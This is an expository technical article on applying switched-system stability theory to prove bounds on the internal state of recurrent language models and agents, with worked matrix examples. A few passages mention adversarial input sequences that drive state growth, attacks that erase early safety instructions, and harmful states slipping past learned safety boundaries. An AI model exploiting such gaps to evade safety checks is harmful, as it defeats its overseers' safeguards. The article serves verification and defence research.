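# Bounding the long-run behaviour of recurrent and agentic models with switched-system stability theory

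## Sequence models as switched systems

A recurrent model reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory, called its *state*, from each item to the next. The state is a vector or matrix of real numbers. Classical recurrent neural networks work this way, as do newer language-model designs such as Mamba. An agent, a program in which a model repeatedly acts and observes the result, runs a similar loop if we count whatever it carries between steps as its state. Switched-system stability theory, a branch of control theory, studies processes that apply one update rule from a collection at each step. It provides ways to prove that the state stays within bounds whichever rules are applied and however long the process runs. For a recurrent model, such a proof covers every input of every length.

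### What a recurrent model does at each step

Most modern recurrent models share one update. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write it as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The *transition matrix* $A_t$ multiplies the old state and so determines how much of it is kept. $B_t$ maps the new input into the state, and $C_t$ maps the state to the output. The state normally starts at zero, and earlier inputs can affect the output only through $h_t$. In Mamba the matrices depend partly on the input, which is why they carry the index $t$.

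Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the plain version of older recurrent networks as $h_t = f(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$, where the weights are the same at every step and $f$ is nonlinear. If $f$ replaces negative entries with zero, as the common ReLU function does, the signs of the entries in the sum inside $f$ determine which rows of $W_h$ are used at that step. The effective matrix again changes from step to step, but here it depends partly on the state.

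Writing out the linear update from the start shows where the danger lies:

$$h_t = A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_1 h_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} A_t \cdots A_{s+1} B_s x_s .$$

Every term contains a product of transition matrices. If long products shrink geometrically and each $B_s x_s$ stays below some fixed size, a geometric series bounds the sum, so the state stays bounded. If some order of matrices gives products that grow, an input that triggers that order may make the state grow without limit. The first step in the theory is therefore to leave out the inputs and determine how fast products of matrices can grow.

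### Why long inputs are a safety problem

Developers train recurrent models on sequences of limited length and then run them on longer ones, where the state may reach values it never took in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured this effect in a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). By position 8,192, the standard deviation of the numbers in its state had almost doubled. They also found that prediction error rose in several recurrent models once the input passed the training length.

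It is less clear whether the growth causes the errors. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) lists rival explanations, including growth or decay of the state and a state so large that the model never learns to forget. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the errors to unfamiliar states, whatever their size. Brief further training from non-zero starting states corrected the errors, yet the retrained model had a larger state at almost every position. A bound on the state therefore does not guarantee good predictions, but it does rule out runaway growth and gives developers a region of states to train and test on.

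Testing cannot establish the bound. Even with two possible inputs per step, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sequences of length 100, and testing them all would not guarantee that the bound holds at length 101.

Formal verification of recurrent networks also often struggles to cover long-run behaviour. The usual method is *unrolling*, which makes a copy of the network for each time step and stacks the copies as layers with shared weights, so that a verifier for ordinary layered networks can be used. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses unrolling to follow disturbances over a fixed number of steps. The proof covers only those steps, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) warns that the unrolled network becomes very large as the time bound rises. Marzari and Marchesini describe the computation needed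 for one unrolling method as exponential in the number of steps. They add that searching for an *invariant set*, a region the state cannot leave once inside it, removes the time limit, but that precise invariants are hard to find for nonlinear networks.

Instead of checking the worst case, they sample the states that a trained policy visits and estimate how often it misbehaves. They argue that exact worst-case checks take too much computation and include states that no real history produces. Sampling is reasonable when the inputs come from a known environment, but it is poorly suited to inputs chosen by an attacker, who has no reason to stay near the sampled histories. The methods that follow still analyse the worst case, and look for structure that makes the computation feasible.

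### Modes, switching signals and arbitrary switching

Suppose the transition matrix at each step comes from a fixed list $A_1, \dots, A_M$. Each entry on the list is a *mode*. From here on the subscript names the mode, and a sequence $\sigma$, the *switching signal*, says which mode is active at step $t$:

$$h_t = A_{\sigma(t)}\, h_{t-1} .$$

This is a switched linear system, and *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (Ninite and Jungers, 2026) uses essentially the same form. In a toy language model with two tokens and one matrix per token, the text is the switching signal.

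*Arbitrary switching* is the assumption that any mode may follow any other, whatever the state. It covers the ReLU network above, where the state helps to pick the mode, because it allows every sequence of modes the state could produce. The assumption is pessimistic, since no real text contains every sequence of tokens. A stable system can therefore fail the test because of a sequence it would never generate.

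### Measuring growth

A *norm* assigns a length to every vector. The matching *matrix norm* $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector, and it satisfies $\|AB\| \le \|A\|\,\|B\|$, since two stretches in a row cannot exceed the product of their maxima. The *spectral radius* $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. It gives the long-run growth per step when one matrix acts again and again:

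$$\rho(A) = \lim_{k\to\infty} \|A^k\|^{1/k} .$$

With a single mode, the state decays to zero from every start exactly when $\rho(A) < 1$. With two modes, each matrix can meet this condition while switching between them makes the state grow. *The Joint Spectral Radius* (Jungers, 2009) gives a pair of $2\times 2$ matrices that both have spectral radius 0.943, so either one alone sends every state to zero. Their product has spectral radius 1.751, so a system that alternates them grows by about 32 per cent per step on average. This can happen because a matrix with a small spectral radius can still stretch the state in some directions for a while before shrinking it. If the other mode keeps turning the state back into a direction that is about to stretch, the state can keep growing.

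The *joint spectral radius* (JSR) measures the worst that such teamwork can do:

$$\rho(A_1,\dots,A_M) = \lim_{k\to\infty}\ \max_{\sigma}\ \big\|A_{\sigma(k)}\cdots A_{\sigma(2)}A_{\sigma(1)}\big\|^{1/k} .$$

For each length $k$, one finds the largest norm of any product of that length, takes its $k$-th root to get a growth factor per step, and lets $k$ go to infinity. The limit does not depend on the choice of norm, because any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to a constant factor, and the $k$-th root of a constant tends to one.

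A switched system is *stable* if its state tends to zero from every initial state and under every switching signal. The central theorem is that **a switched linear system is stable if and only if its JSR is below one**. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because when the JSR is below one, the norms of all products of length $k$ tend to zero uniformly as $k$ grows, and so the state also tends to zero.

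The other half is harder to prove, because the JSR looks at the worst product of each length separately. Every length could have its own bad product even though no single infinite sequence stays bad. Jungers shows that this can happen with an unbounded collection of matrices, using half the identity matrix together with all matrices $\begin{pmatrix}0 & c\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$ for real $c$. Products of any length can have arbitrarily large norms, yet every infinite product tends to zero. The product becomes zero once it includes two matrices of the second kind, and otherwise repeated halving shrinks it to zero. For bounded collections, which include every finite list, a theorem that Jungers credits to Berger and Wang rules this out. If the JSR is at least one, some infinite sequence of modes has a product that does not tend to zero. If a recurrent model's inputs can select the modes freely,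 an attacker could use that sequence to keep some initial states from decaying to zero.

Ninite and Jungers note that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the joint spectral radius is at most one, so practical methods compute bounds on it.

### A norm as a proof of stability

The JSR involves infinitely many products, but there is a second way to write it that needs none. In the note that introduced the idea in 1960, whose argument Kozyakin (2023), in *An annotated bibliography on the convergence of matrix products*, reproduces, Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang proved that

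$$\rho(A_1,\dots,A_M) = \inf_{\|\cdot\|}\ \max_{i}\ \|A_i\| .$$

The infimum runs over all norms, and each norm is applied to each matrix only once. Any norm gives an upper bound on the JSR, and a well-chosen norm gives a bound as close to the JSR as desired.

Suppose someone finds a norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ in which every mode satisfies $\|A_i\|_* \le \gamma$ for some $\gamma < 1$. Then

$$\|h_t\|_* \le \gamma\, \|h_{t-1}\|_* \le \dots \le \gamma^t\, \|h_0\|_*$$

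whatever the switching signal does. The function $V(h) = \|h\|_*$ is positive everywhere except at zero, and it falls at every step until the state reaches zero. A function with these two properties is a *Lyapunov function*. Physicists will recognise the idea from energy in a system with friction, where one need not follow the motion to know that it must die down. Because this $V$ falls under every mode, it is a *common* Lyapunov function, and $\gamma$ is the *contraction rate*. The set of states with $\|h\|_* \le r$ is also an invariant set for any $r$. A claim about infinitely many sequences has become $M$ inequalities, and anyone can check them without knowing how the norm was found.

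Does a stable system always have such a norm? It does, and the construction is short. Pick $\gamma$ between the JSR and one, and divide every matrix by $\gamma$. The scaled matrices still have a JSR below one, so their products stay bounded. Now define

$$\|h\|_* = \sup_{P}\ |P h| ,$$

where $|\cdot|$ is ordinary length and $P$ runs over all products of the scaled matrices, including the identity. In words, the new length of $h$ is the greatest ordinary length it will ever reach in the scaled system. Apply one mode $A_i$ to $h$. Then $|P A_i h| = \gamma\,|P (A_i/\gamma) h|$, and $P(A_i/\gamma)$ is itself one of the products in the supremum, so $\|A_i h\|_* \le \gamma \|h\|_*$. Berger (2025), in *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems*, states the result in the form most useful here: for any rate above the JSR there is a norm in which every trajectory shrinks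 at least that fast, or, for a rate above one, grows no faster.

The construction defines the norm through infinitely many products, so it proves that a certificate exists but doesn't provide one explicitly. The infimum also may not be attained. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ has JSR one, but the top-right entry of its $k$-th power is $k$, so its powers grow without bound and no norm gives it the value one. Systems close to the stability boundary are therefore hard to certify, and it is wise to leave some margin in the design.

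### Two matrices worked by hand

Let $a$ be a positive number and take two modes:

$$A_1 = a\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = a\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} .$$

$A_1$ adds the second entry of the state to the first, $A_2$ adds the first to the second, and both then multiply the result by $a$. Both matrices are triangular with $a$ on the diagonal, so each has spectral radius $a$ and is stable on its own for any $a$ below one.

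Now alternate them. The product over two steps is

$$A_1 A_2 = a^2\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} .$$

Without the factor $a^2$, the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 1 = 0$, and the larger is $(3+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 2.618$. Its square root is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Alternating the modes therefore gives a growth factor of about $1.618a$ per step, so the JSR is at least that large. The golden ratio appears because alternating the modes generates Fibonacci numbers. If the state starts at $(1,1)$ and we ignore the factor $a$, it becomes $(2,1)$, $(2,3)$, $(5,3)$ and then $(5,8)$.

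For the upper bound, try the ordinary Euclidean norm. The norm of a matrix $A$ is then the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $A^{\top}A$, and

$$A_1^{\top}A_1 = a^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

leads to the same equation $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 1 = 0$. So $\|A_1\| = 1.618a$, and by symmetry $\|A_2\|$ is the same. No switching signal can beat $1.618a$ per step, alternation achieves it, and the JSR is exactly $1.618a$. The system is stable for $a$ below $1/1.618 \approx 0.618$ and unstable from there on.

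At $a = 0.6$ the JSR is 0.971, and Euclidean length is a common Lyapunov function with that contraction rate. If the state is measured by its largest entry instead, each matrix has norm $2a = 1.2$, which is too large to prove stability. At $a = 0.7$ the JSR is 1.133. Starting from the state $(1,1)$, fifty steps of $A_1$ alone shrink both entries below one millionth, while fifty alternating steps bring the larger entry to about 593.

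Random testing can miss the problem. Suppose a fair coin picks the mode at each step, starting from a state $(p,q)$ with positive entries. The sum of the entries becomes $a(p+2q)$ under $A_1$ and $a(2p+q)$ under $A_2$, so each step multiplies it by $1.5a$ on average.

| $a$ | One mode repeated | Fair coin, average sum | Alternation (the JSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.971 |
| 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.975 | 1.052 |
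| 0.70 | 0.700 | 1.050 | 1.133 |

In the middle row, the average sum shrinks by 2.5 per cent per step. After 1,000 steps it is about $10^{-11}$ of its starting value, and since the sum is never negative, at most about one random run in a hundred billion can end with a larger sum than it began with. Tests on random sequences would therefore almost certainly miss the instability that a user can trigger by alternating the two tokens.

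The simple answer depends partly on scaling both matrices equally. Hare, Morris and colleagues (2010), in *An Explicit Counterexample to the Lagarias-Wang Finiteness Conjecture*, studied the same pair with $a = 1$ but multiplied only the second matrix by a constant. For one value of that constant, about 0.7493, no repeating pattern of modes of any length attains the JSR. A search through repeating patterns would then approach the worst growth rate without reaching it.

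### From matrix theory to neural networks

In their three-page note, Rota and Strang wrote that the idea came up during work in matrix theory. It drew little attention until the 1990s, when Ingrid Daubechies and Jeffrey Lagarias used it to study the smoothness of wavelets, the short wave-shaped functions with which engineers break signals into parts. The JSR of a pair of matrices determines whether certain wavelets are continuous. Control theorists adopted the JSR as the exact test for stability under switching, and Hare and colleagues list further uses in coding theory, combinatorics and the numerical solution of differential equations. More recent work involves neural networks. In *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Debauche, Edwards and colleagues (2023) trained networks to serve as the Lyapunov function. *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (Deidda,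 Guglielmi and Tudisco, 2025) treats each layer of a deep network as one step of a switched system and extends the JSR to a class of nonlinear maps that includes many networks with non-negative weights. In reinforcement learning, *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026) uses the JSR to analyse the updates of a learning algorithm, where each mode consists of a matrix and an added constant.

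## Choosing what the guarantee says

A joint spectral radius below one proves that the state decays to zero when the model receives no input. A working model receives an input at every step, so its state keeps moving, and a useful guarantee has to specify where the state can go. Before computing anything, the analyst has to choose the region the state must stay in, the inputs the model may receive, the number of steps covered, and whether the claim concerns one run or the distance between two runs.

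### Guarantees about a single run

Write $u_t = B_t x_t$ for what the input adds to the state, so that

$$h_t = A_{\sigma(t)}\, h_{t-1} + u_t .$$

In a model such as Mamba, each token determines both the mode and the added vector. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, instead use one signal to select the matrices and another to drive the state, and they look for guarantees that hold for every possible selection. This approach is conservative because it allows pairings of matrix and vector that no token produces, but it lets us bound the two separately.

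The weakest guarantee is *boundedness*, which means that the length of the state never exceeds some number $R$. $R$ may be unknown or depend on the starting state, so boundedness alone does not give a region to check.

An *invariance* guarantee specifies a set $S$ that the state never leaves once inside. The set is invariant if no mode and no allowed input can take a state out of $S$ in a single step. By induction, the guarantee then holds for inputs of any length. If $S$ also lies inside the safe region, every run that starts in $S$ stays safe forever. The safe region itself is often not invariant, because a state near its edge may be about to leave. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) studies invariance for switched systems with bounded additive inputs.

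*Exponential stability* concerns the system without inputs. It requires constants $C \ge 1$ and $\gamma < 1$ such that

$$\|A_{\sigma(t)} \cdots A_{\sigma(1)}\| \le C\gamma^t$$

for every switching signal. As Petreczky, Ortega and colleagues (2026) note in *Stability of input-output maps and their minimal realizations*, this is equivalent to a JSR below one. The constant $C$ allows for early growth before the decay takes over.

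*Input-to-state stability* brings the inputs back. It requires

$$\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, t) + \kappa\big(\max_{s \le t} \|u_s\|\big),$$

where $\beta$ falls to zero as $t$ grows and $\kappa$ rises from zero with the size of the inputs. The effect of the starting state fades, and the largest input sets the bound that remains. For linear modes this follows from exponential stability. If every $u_s$ has length at most $b$, summing the geometric series gives

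$$\|h_t\| \le C\gamma^t \|h_0\| + \frac{C\,b}{1-\gamma} .$$

### From a contraction rate to a region

The formula is simplest when $\gamma$ is a contraction rate in some norm, so that $C = 1$. Measure the inputs in that norm too, and let $b$ be the largest length they can add. If the state has length at most $r$, its next length is at most $\gamma r + b$. This is no larger than $r$ exactly when

$$r \ge \frac{b}{1-\gamma} .$$

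So the ball of radius $b/(1-\gamma)$ and every larger ball are invariant. A state that starts at zero has length at most $b(1-\gamma^t)/(1-\gamma)$ after $t$ steps.

For the two matrices worked by hand earlier, with $a = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.971$ in Euclidean length, the radius is about $34b$, and this bound is tight. $A_1$ stretches the direction $(1, 1.618)$ most and turns it into the direction $(1.618, 1)$. $A_2$ stretches that new direction most and turns it back into the first. If the modes alternate and every input adds length $b$ along the current direction, the length of the state climbs towards $34b$.

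Now let $b = 1$ and suppose the safe region is the ball of radius 10. A state that starts at zero is guaranteed to stay inside for any input of up to 11 tokens. The guarantee fails for longer inputs because the alternating sequence takes the state outside at step 12.

Small changes to the matrices move the radius a long way:

| $a$ | Contraction rate $\gamma$ | Radius of the invariant ball | Steps until at most 5% of an old state remains |
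|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.809 | $5.2b$ | 15 |
| 0.55 | 0.890 | $9.1b$ | 26 |
| 0.60 | 0.971 | $34.3b$ | 102 |
| 0.61 | 0.987 | $76.9b$ | 229 |

If the ball does not fit inside the safe region, an invariant set of another shape still might. *Stability of Switched Affine Systems* (2022) studies systems in which each mode multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant. A model with a finite vocabulary, in its simplest form, is such a system. When the matrices are stable under arbitrary switching, the sets of reachable states converge to a smallest invariant set. Wang and Axehill turn this idea into an exact test for exponentially stable systems with bounded inputs. A closed safe region contains an invariant set if and only if the smallest closed invariant set fits inside it.

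If it does not fit, no starting state is safe forever, and choosing a different norm cannot help. The designer has to shrink the inputs, make the modes contract faster, accept a larger region or restrict the switching, for example by requiring a minimum dwell time in each mode.

### A low rate can hide a large transient

It is tempting to put a spectral radius into the radius formula, because it is easy to compute. The matrix

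$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

shows what can go wrong. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every starting state eventually decays. But the top-right entry of $A^k$ is $10k \times 0.9^{k-1}$, which climbs to about 38.7 at steps 9 and 10. A state that starts at $(0,1)$ does not become shorter than it began until step 63.

Inputs make this worse. Adding $(0,1)$ at every step makes the second entry settle at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The second entry then adds 100 to the first at each step, and the first settles at 1,000. Using 0.9 in the formula gives a radius of only 10, which is wrong because 0.9 is not a contraction rate in Euclidean length. One step of this matrix can stretch a state more than tenfold.

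A different norm fixes the argument. If the state $(p,q)$ has length $\max(|p|, 200|q|)$, the matrix contracts by a factor of 0.95, the input $(0,1)$ has length 200, and the radius is $200/0.05 = 4{,}000$. This proves that $|p| \le 4{,}000$ and $|q| \le 20$, bounds that are correct but loose. The rate, the input bound and the region must all use the same norm.

For a single matrix, the *Kreiss constant* gives warning of such transients:

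$$\mathcal{K}(A) = \sup_{|z|>1} (|z|-1)\,\|(zI-A)^{-1}\| .$$

It is about 25 for this matrix. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) explains that the peak of $\|A^k\|$ is never below the Kreiss constant and exceeds it by a factor that grows at most linearly with the dimension. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) adds that the peak can be arbitrarily large even when the spectral radius is below one. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019) gave the first algorithms that compute the constant to any accuracy.

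Neural networks show the same pattern. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) studied small transformers that apply one block of weights repeatedly and keep a fraction of the old state each time. When that fraction was the same for every coordinate, small disturbances to a settled state always died out eventually, although a single step could enlarge them. In a stress test that shrank the network's activations almost to nothing, disturbances grew up to 147-fold over the next eight steps before the state returned to its earlier value. A monitor that checks whether the state stays within a tight safe region would raise an alarm during such a transient, even if eventual decay had been proved.

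### Guarantees about two runs

*Incremental stability* compares two runs on the same input and requires their states to converge, wherever they started. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, use a version that also allows the inputs to differ:

$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0 - h'_0\|, t) + \kappa\big(\max_{s \le t}\|x_s - x'_s\|\big) .$$

If a zero state with zero input stays at zero, incremental input-to-state stability implies the ordinary kind, because any run can be compared with the all-zero run. For a sequence model, the incremental property means that recent inputs determine the state and that the effect of an early corruption eventually fades.

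When the input alone picks the mode, two runs on the same input use the same matrix at every step. The added vectors cancel, which leaves

$$h_t - h'_t = A_{\sigma(t)}\,(h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}),$$

and a JSR below one makes the difference vanish. When the state picks the mode, this argument can fail. Consider a single number that follows $h/2 + 1$ when $h \ge 0$ and $h/2 - 1$ when $h < 0$. Each rule halves distances, and the interval from $-2$ to $2$ is invariant. Yet a run that starts at 0.01 approaches 2, while one that starts at $-0.01$ approaches $-2$. An agent whose memory passes through a hard threshold could turn two nearly identical histories into lasting differences in the same way, with its state bounded throughout.

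Convergence does not imply boundedness either, so both properties are worth proving. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the example $h_{t+1} = h_t/2 - t/2 - 1$. The gap between any two runs halves at every step, but the run that starts at zero is at $-t$ after $t$ steps because the driving term keeps growing in magnitude. They prove that if an incrementally stable system also has a closed and bounded invariant set, all runs converge to one bounded trajectory.

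Delays can also destabilise a system. *Intrinsic Stability* (Reber and Webb, 2019) describes a two-neuron network that settles down without delays but becomes unstable when its signals arrive up to three steps late. The paper proposes a stricter test, which records in a matrix how strongly each entry of the state can affect every other entry in one step and requires the matrix's spectral radius to be below one. Any system that passes this test forgets its starting state exponentially fast and remains stable under any pattern of delays.

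### What contraction costs in memory

A contracting model gradually forgets old states. At a contraction rate of 0.97, what remains of a state after 100 steps is at most $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 per cent, of its original length. Raising the rate towards one preserves more of the past but enlarges the invariant ball, as the table above shows.

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, makes the trade-off precise for forecasting. In a recurrence that contracts uniformly at rate $\gamma$, the influence of an input $j$ steps back is at most a constant times $\gamma^{j-1}$. If the best forecast gives past inputs weights that fall off as a power of $j$, the excess error can approach zero only if $\gamma$ approaches one. The error that contraction adds depends on the task. In Song's experiments, a contracting model fitted a target almost exactly when the target's memory faded exponentially at a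 matching rate.

*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) reports that stable models often performed as well as unstable ones on benchmark tasks. It concludes that either those tasks did not need long memory or the unstable models did not have it. That is encouraging for short tasks, but benchmarks from 2018 are weak evidence of how stable models would perform on documents of 100,000 tokens.

Designers can give each coordinate, or *channel*, its own rate, but a single slow channel then sets the overall rate. In one of Buehlmaier's networks, raising the retained fraction from 0.5 to 0.99 in one of 32 channels cut the distance between the spectral radius and one from 0.099 to 0.009. If the transition matrices are diagonal, a box describes the state better than a ball because each channel has its own bound. A channel that keeps at most a fraction $\gamma_i$ of its value and receives at most $b_i$ stays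 within $b_i/(1-\gamma_i)$. This bound is $100b_i$ for a slow channel with $\gamma_i = 0.99$, while channels with $\gamma_i = 0.5$ keep their bound of $2b_i$.

Some forgetting is desirable. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's predictions on a full text with its predictions when the early tokens were missing. Models that failed on long inputs depended far too much on the first tokens. Incremental stability limits how much the state depends on these tokens, since removing them only changes the state from which the model reads the rest of the text. But the same property weakens a safety instruction that appears only at the start of a long input, and some attacks on recurrent language models work by speeding up this forgetting.

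### From the state to the output

People care about what the model outputs, so the safe region has to come from the *readout*, the map from state to output. Suppose the readout is $y = C^{\top}h$ with a fixed matrix $C$, and the output must satisfy $d^{\top}y \le c$. The state must then satisfy $(Cd)^{\top}h \le c$, so the safe region is a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A Euclidean ball of radius $R$ around zero lies inside the half-space when $R\,\|Cd\| \le c$. This kind of condition works well for a quantity with a limit, such as the force a robot's controller may apply.

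A bound on the length of the state is a poor guarantee when the output is a choice of words. Suppose a language model gives each token a score that is linear in the state and outputs the token with the highest score. Multiplying the state by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so every ball around zero, however small, contains a state for each token the model can produce. A bound on length alone therefore rules out no output, and a useful region has to exclude some directions of the state.

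The reverse also happens. When Buehlmaier trained without a limit on the retained fraction, the state exploded at high learning rates, but this was not visible in the loss because a final normalisation step rescaled the state before the readout. Petreczky and colleagues show that if the outputs of a switched linear system decay uniformly, the state of every *minimal* model that produces them is exponentially stable. A minimal model has the fewest state dimensions that can reproduce the outputs. In a non-minimal model, part of the state can grow without affecting the outputs.

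A model may settle into a stable state that is useless for its task. Buehlmaier trained a looped transformer to copy a symbol across a gap using eight passes through its block. It was right every time after eight passes, 42 per cent of the time after ten, and no better than chance from twelve onwards. Training had made the settled state more stable, but the readout could no longer recover the answer from it. Zubić and Scaramuzza found a similar result when they trained a Mamba-based forecaster to respect a stability condition. Violations fell by about 92 per cent and the state was more stable under injected noise, but forecasts from the corrupted data were no more accurate.

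For harmful text, nobody can write down the safe region from first principles, so researchers learn it from examples. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that fits half-spaces to a language model's internal activations and treats the intersection of those half-spaces as the safe region. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) refined the method by first converting the activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, two half-spaces per type of harm were usually enough to classify about 95 to 99 per cent of examples correctly.

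Half-spaces suit invariant-set methods, which can handle flat boundaries exactly, although here the boundaries are flat in the translated features and not in the activations. The larger difficulty is that any error in the safe region carries over to the guarantee. Uehara and colleagues tested on examples like those in the training data and left adversarial prompts to future work. An attacker would look for harmful states on the safe side of the learned boundary, and a proof that the state never leaves the region would not rule them out.

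## Writing the model as a switched or piecewise-affine system

The guarantees above apply to a list of matrices with bounded inputs, and most neural networks are not written in that form. To translate a network, an analyst replaces each nonlinear operation with a set of matrices. The set must cover everything the operation can do, or a proof about the set guarantees nothing about the network. The set can also include behaviour the network never shows, but this makes a proof harder to find.

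Some recurrent networks need no translation. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a text model with no nonlinearity in its recurrence:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t} .$$

Every token has its own matrix and its own added vector, so there are as many modes as tokens in the vocabulary.

It is tempting to absorb the vector into the matrix by adding a coordinate to the state that always equals one. The enlarged matrix

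$$\begin{pmatrix} W_{x} & b_{x} \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has an eigenvalue of one, so the JSR of the enlarged list is at least one however stable the network is. The stability test should use only the matrices $W_x$, as *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning* (2026) does for systems of this kind, and treat the vectors as bounded inputs.

### ReLU networks and their activation patterns

A recurrent network with ReLU units computes its next state $h'$ as

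$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + Ux + b) .$$

To translate it, first compute the sum $v = Wh + Ux + b$. Then build a diagonal matrix $D$ with a one in position $i$ if $v_i$ is positive and a zero otherwise. Multiplying $v$ by $D$ has the same effect as ReLU, so

$$h' = DW\,h + D(Ux + b) .$$

$D$ is the *activation pattern*, and the mode's matrix is $DW$, which is $W$ with zeros in the rows of the inactive units. For a fixed input, the states that produce a given pattern satisfy one linear inequality per unit, so they form a polyhedron. The network is therefore a *piecewise-affine system*, meaning that on each of finitely many polyhedral regions, its update multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. The regions shift when the input changes.

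Each of the $n$ units is either on or off, which gives up to $2^n$ modes. If $W$ is invertible, all $2^n$ patterns occur, because every possible sum $v$ comes from some state. Listing the modes is practical only for small networks.

The same matrices also describe the difference between two runs on the same input. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between zero and one, a property that Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, use to compare two inputs to a layer. The difference therefore evolves as

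$$h'_1 - h'_2 = SW\,(h_1 - h_2),$$

where $S$ is diagonal with entries between zero and one. Any such $S$ is a weighted average of activation patterns, so $SW$ lies in the *convex hull* of the mode matrices, the set of all their weighted averages.

Taking the convex hull of the matrices does not change their JSR. In any norm, a weighted average of matrices is no larger than the largest of them, so a contraction rate for the list also holds for the hull. A ReLU network is therefore incrementally stable if the JSR is below one, even though the mode depends partly on the state. The earlier example, in which two runs started close together and ended far apart, relied on a discontinuous update, whereas a ReLU network's update is continuous.

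### A bound that covers every pattern

Take the two-unit network with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The system's four modes are $W$, $W$ with either row set to zero, and the zero matrix. The Euclidean norm of $W$ is 2, because $W$ sends $(0,1)$ to $(-2,0)$, so the system fails the simple test that every mode has norm below 1.

Now write $|W|$ for the matrix of absolute values. Switching units off only replaces entries with zeros, so every entry of $|DW|$ is at most the matching entry of $|W|$. Multiplying $k$ modes together and applying the triangle inequality to each entry gives

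$$|D_k W \cdots D_1 W| \le |W|^k ,$$

entry by entry. No product can grow faster than the powers of $|W|$, and the JSR is at most the spectral radius $\rho(|W|)$. One eigenvalue calculation covers all $2^n$ patterns.

In the example, the eigenvalues of $|W|$ solve $\lambda^2 = 0.8$, so the bound is 0.894. The bound is exact because $W$ is one of the modes and its spectral radius is also 0.894.

The matching eigenvector of $|W|$, $(2.236, 1)$, gives the shape of a box that contracts. If $|h_1| \le 2.236$ and $|h_2| \le 1$, one step without input leaves $|h_1| \le 2 \times 1 = 2$ and $|h_2| \le 0.4 \times 2.236 = 0.894$. The step multiplies both limits by 0.894, whatever the pattern.

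The same calculation can include inputs. If each entry of $Ux + b$ stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, a box with limits $m_1$ and $m_2$ is invariant when $m_1 \ge 2m_2 + 0.1$ and $m_2 \ge 0.4m_1 + 0.1$. Both conditions hold with equality at $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_2 = 0.7$.

The real network's state stays in a much smaller box. After one step both entries of the state are non-negative, so the weight $-2$ can only lower the first sum. From then on $h_1$ is at most 0.1, and after one more step $h_2$ is at most $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.14$. The analysis gives a larger box because arbitrary switching lets the first unit stay active at states where the network would turn it off. Methods that track where each mode applies can give a tighter bound.

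Absolute values also discard cancellation between positive and negative weights. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

is a rotation combined with a shrinking factor of 0.849. Its Euclidean norm is 0.849, and switching units off cannot raise it, so the network is stable. The absolute-value bound is 1.2 and fails. Both tests are cheap, so it makes sense to run both.

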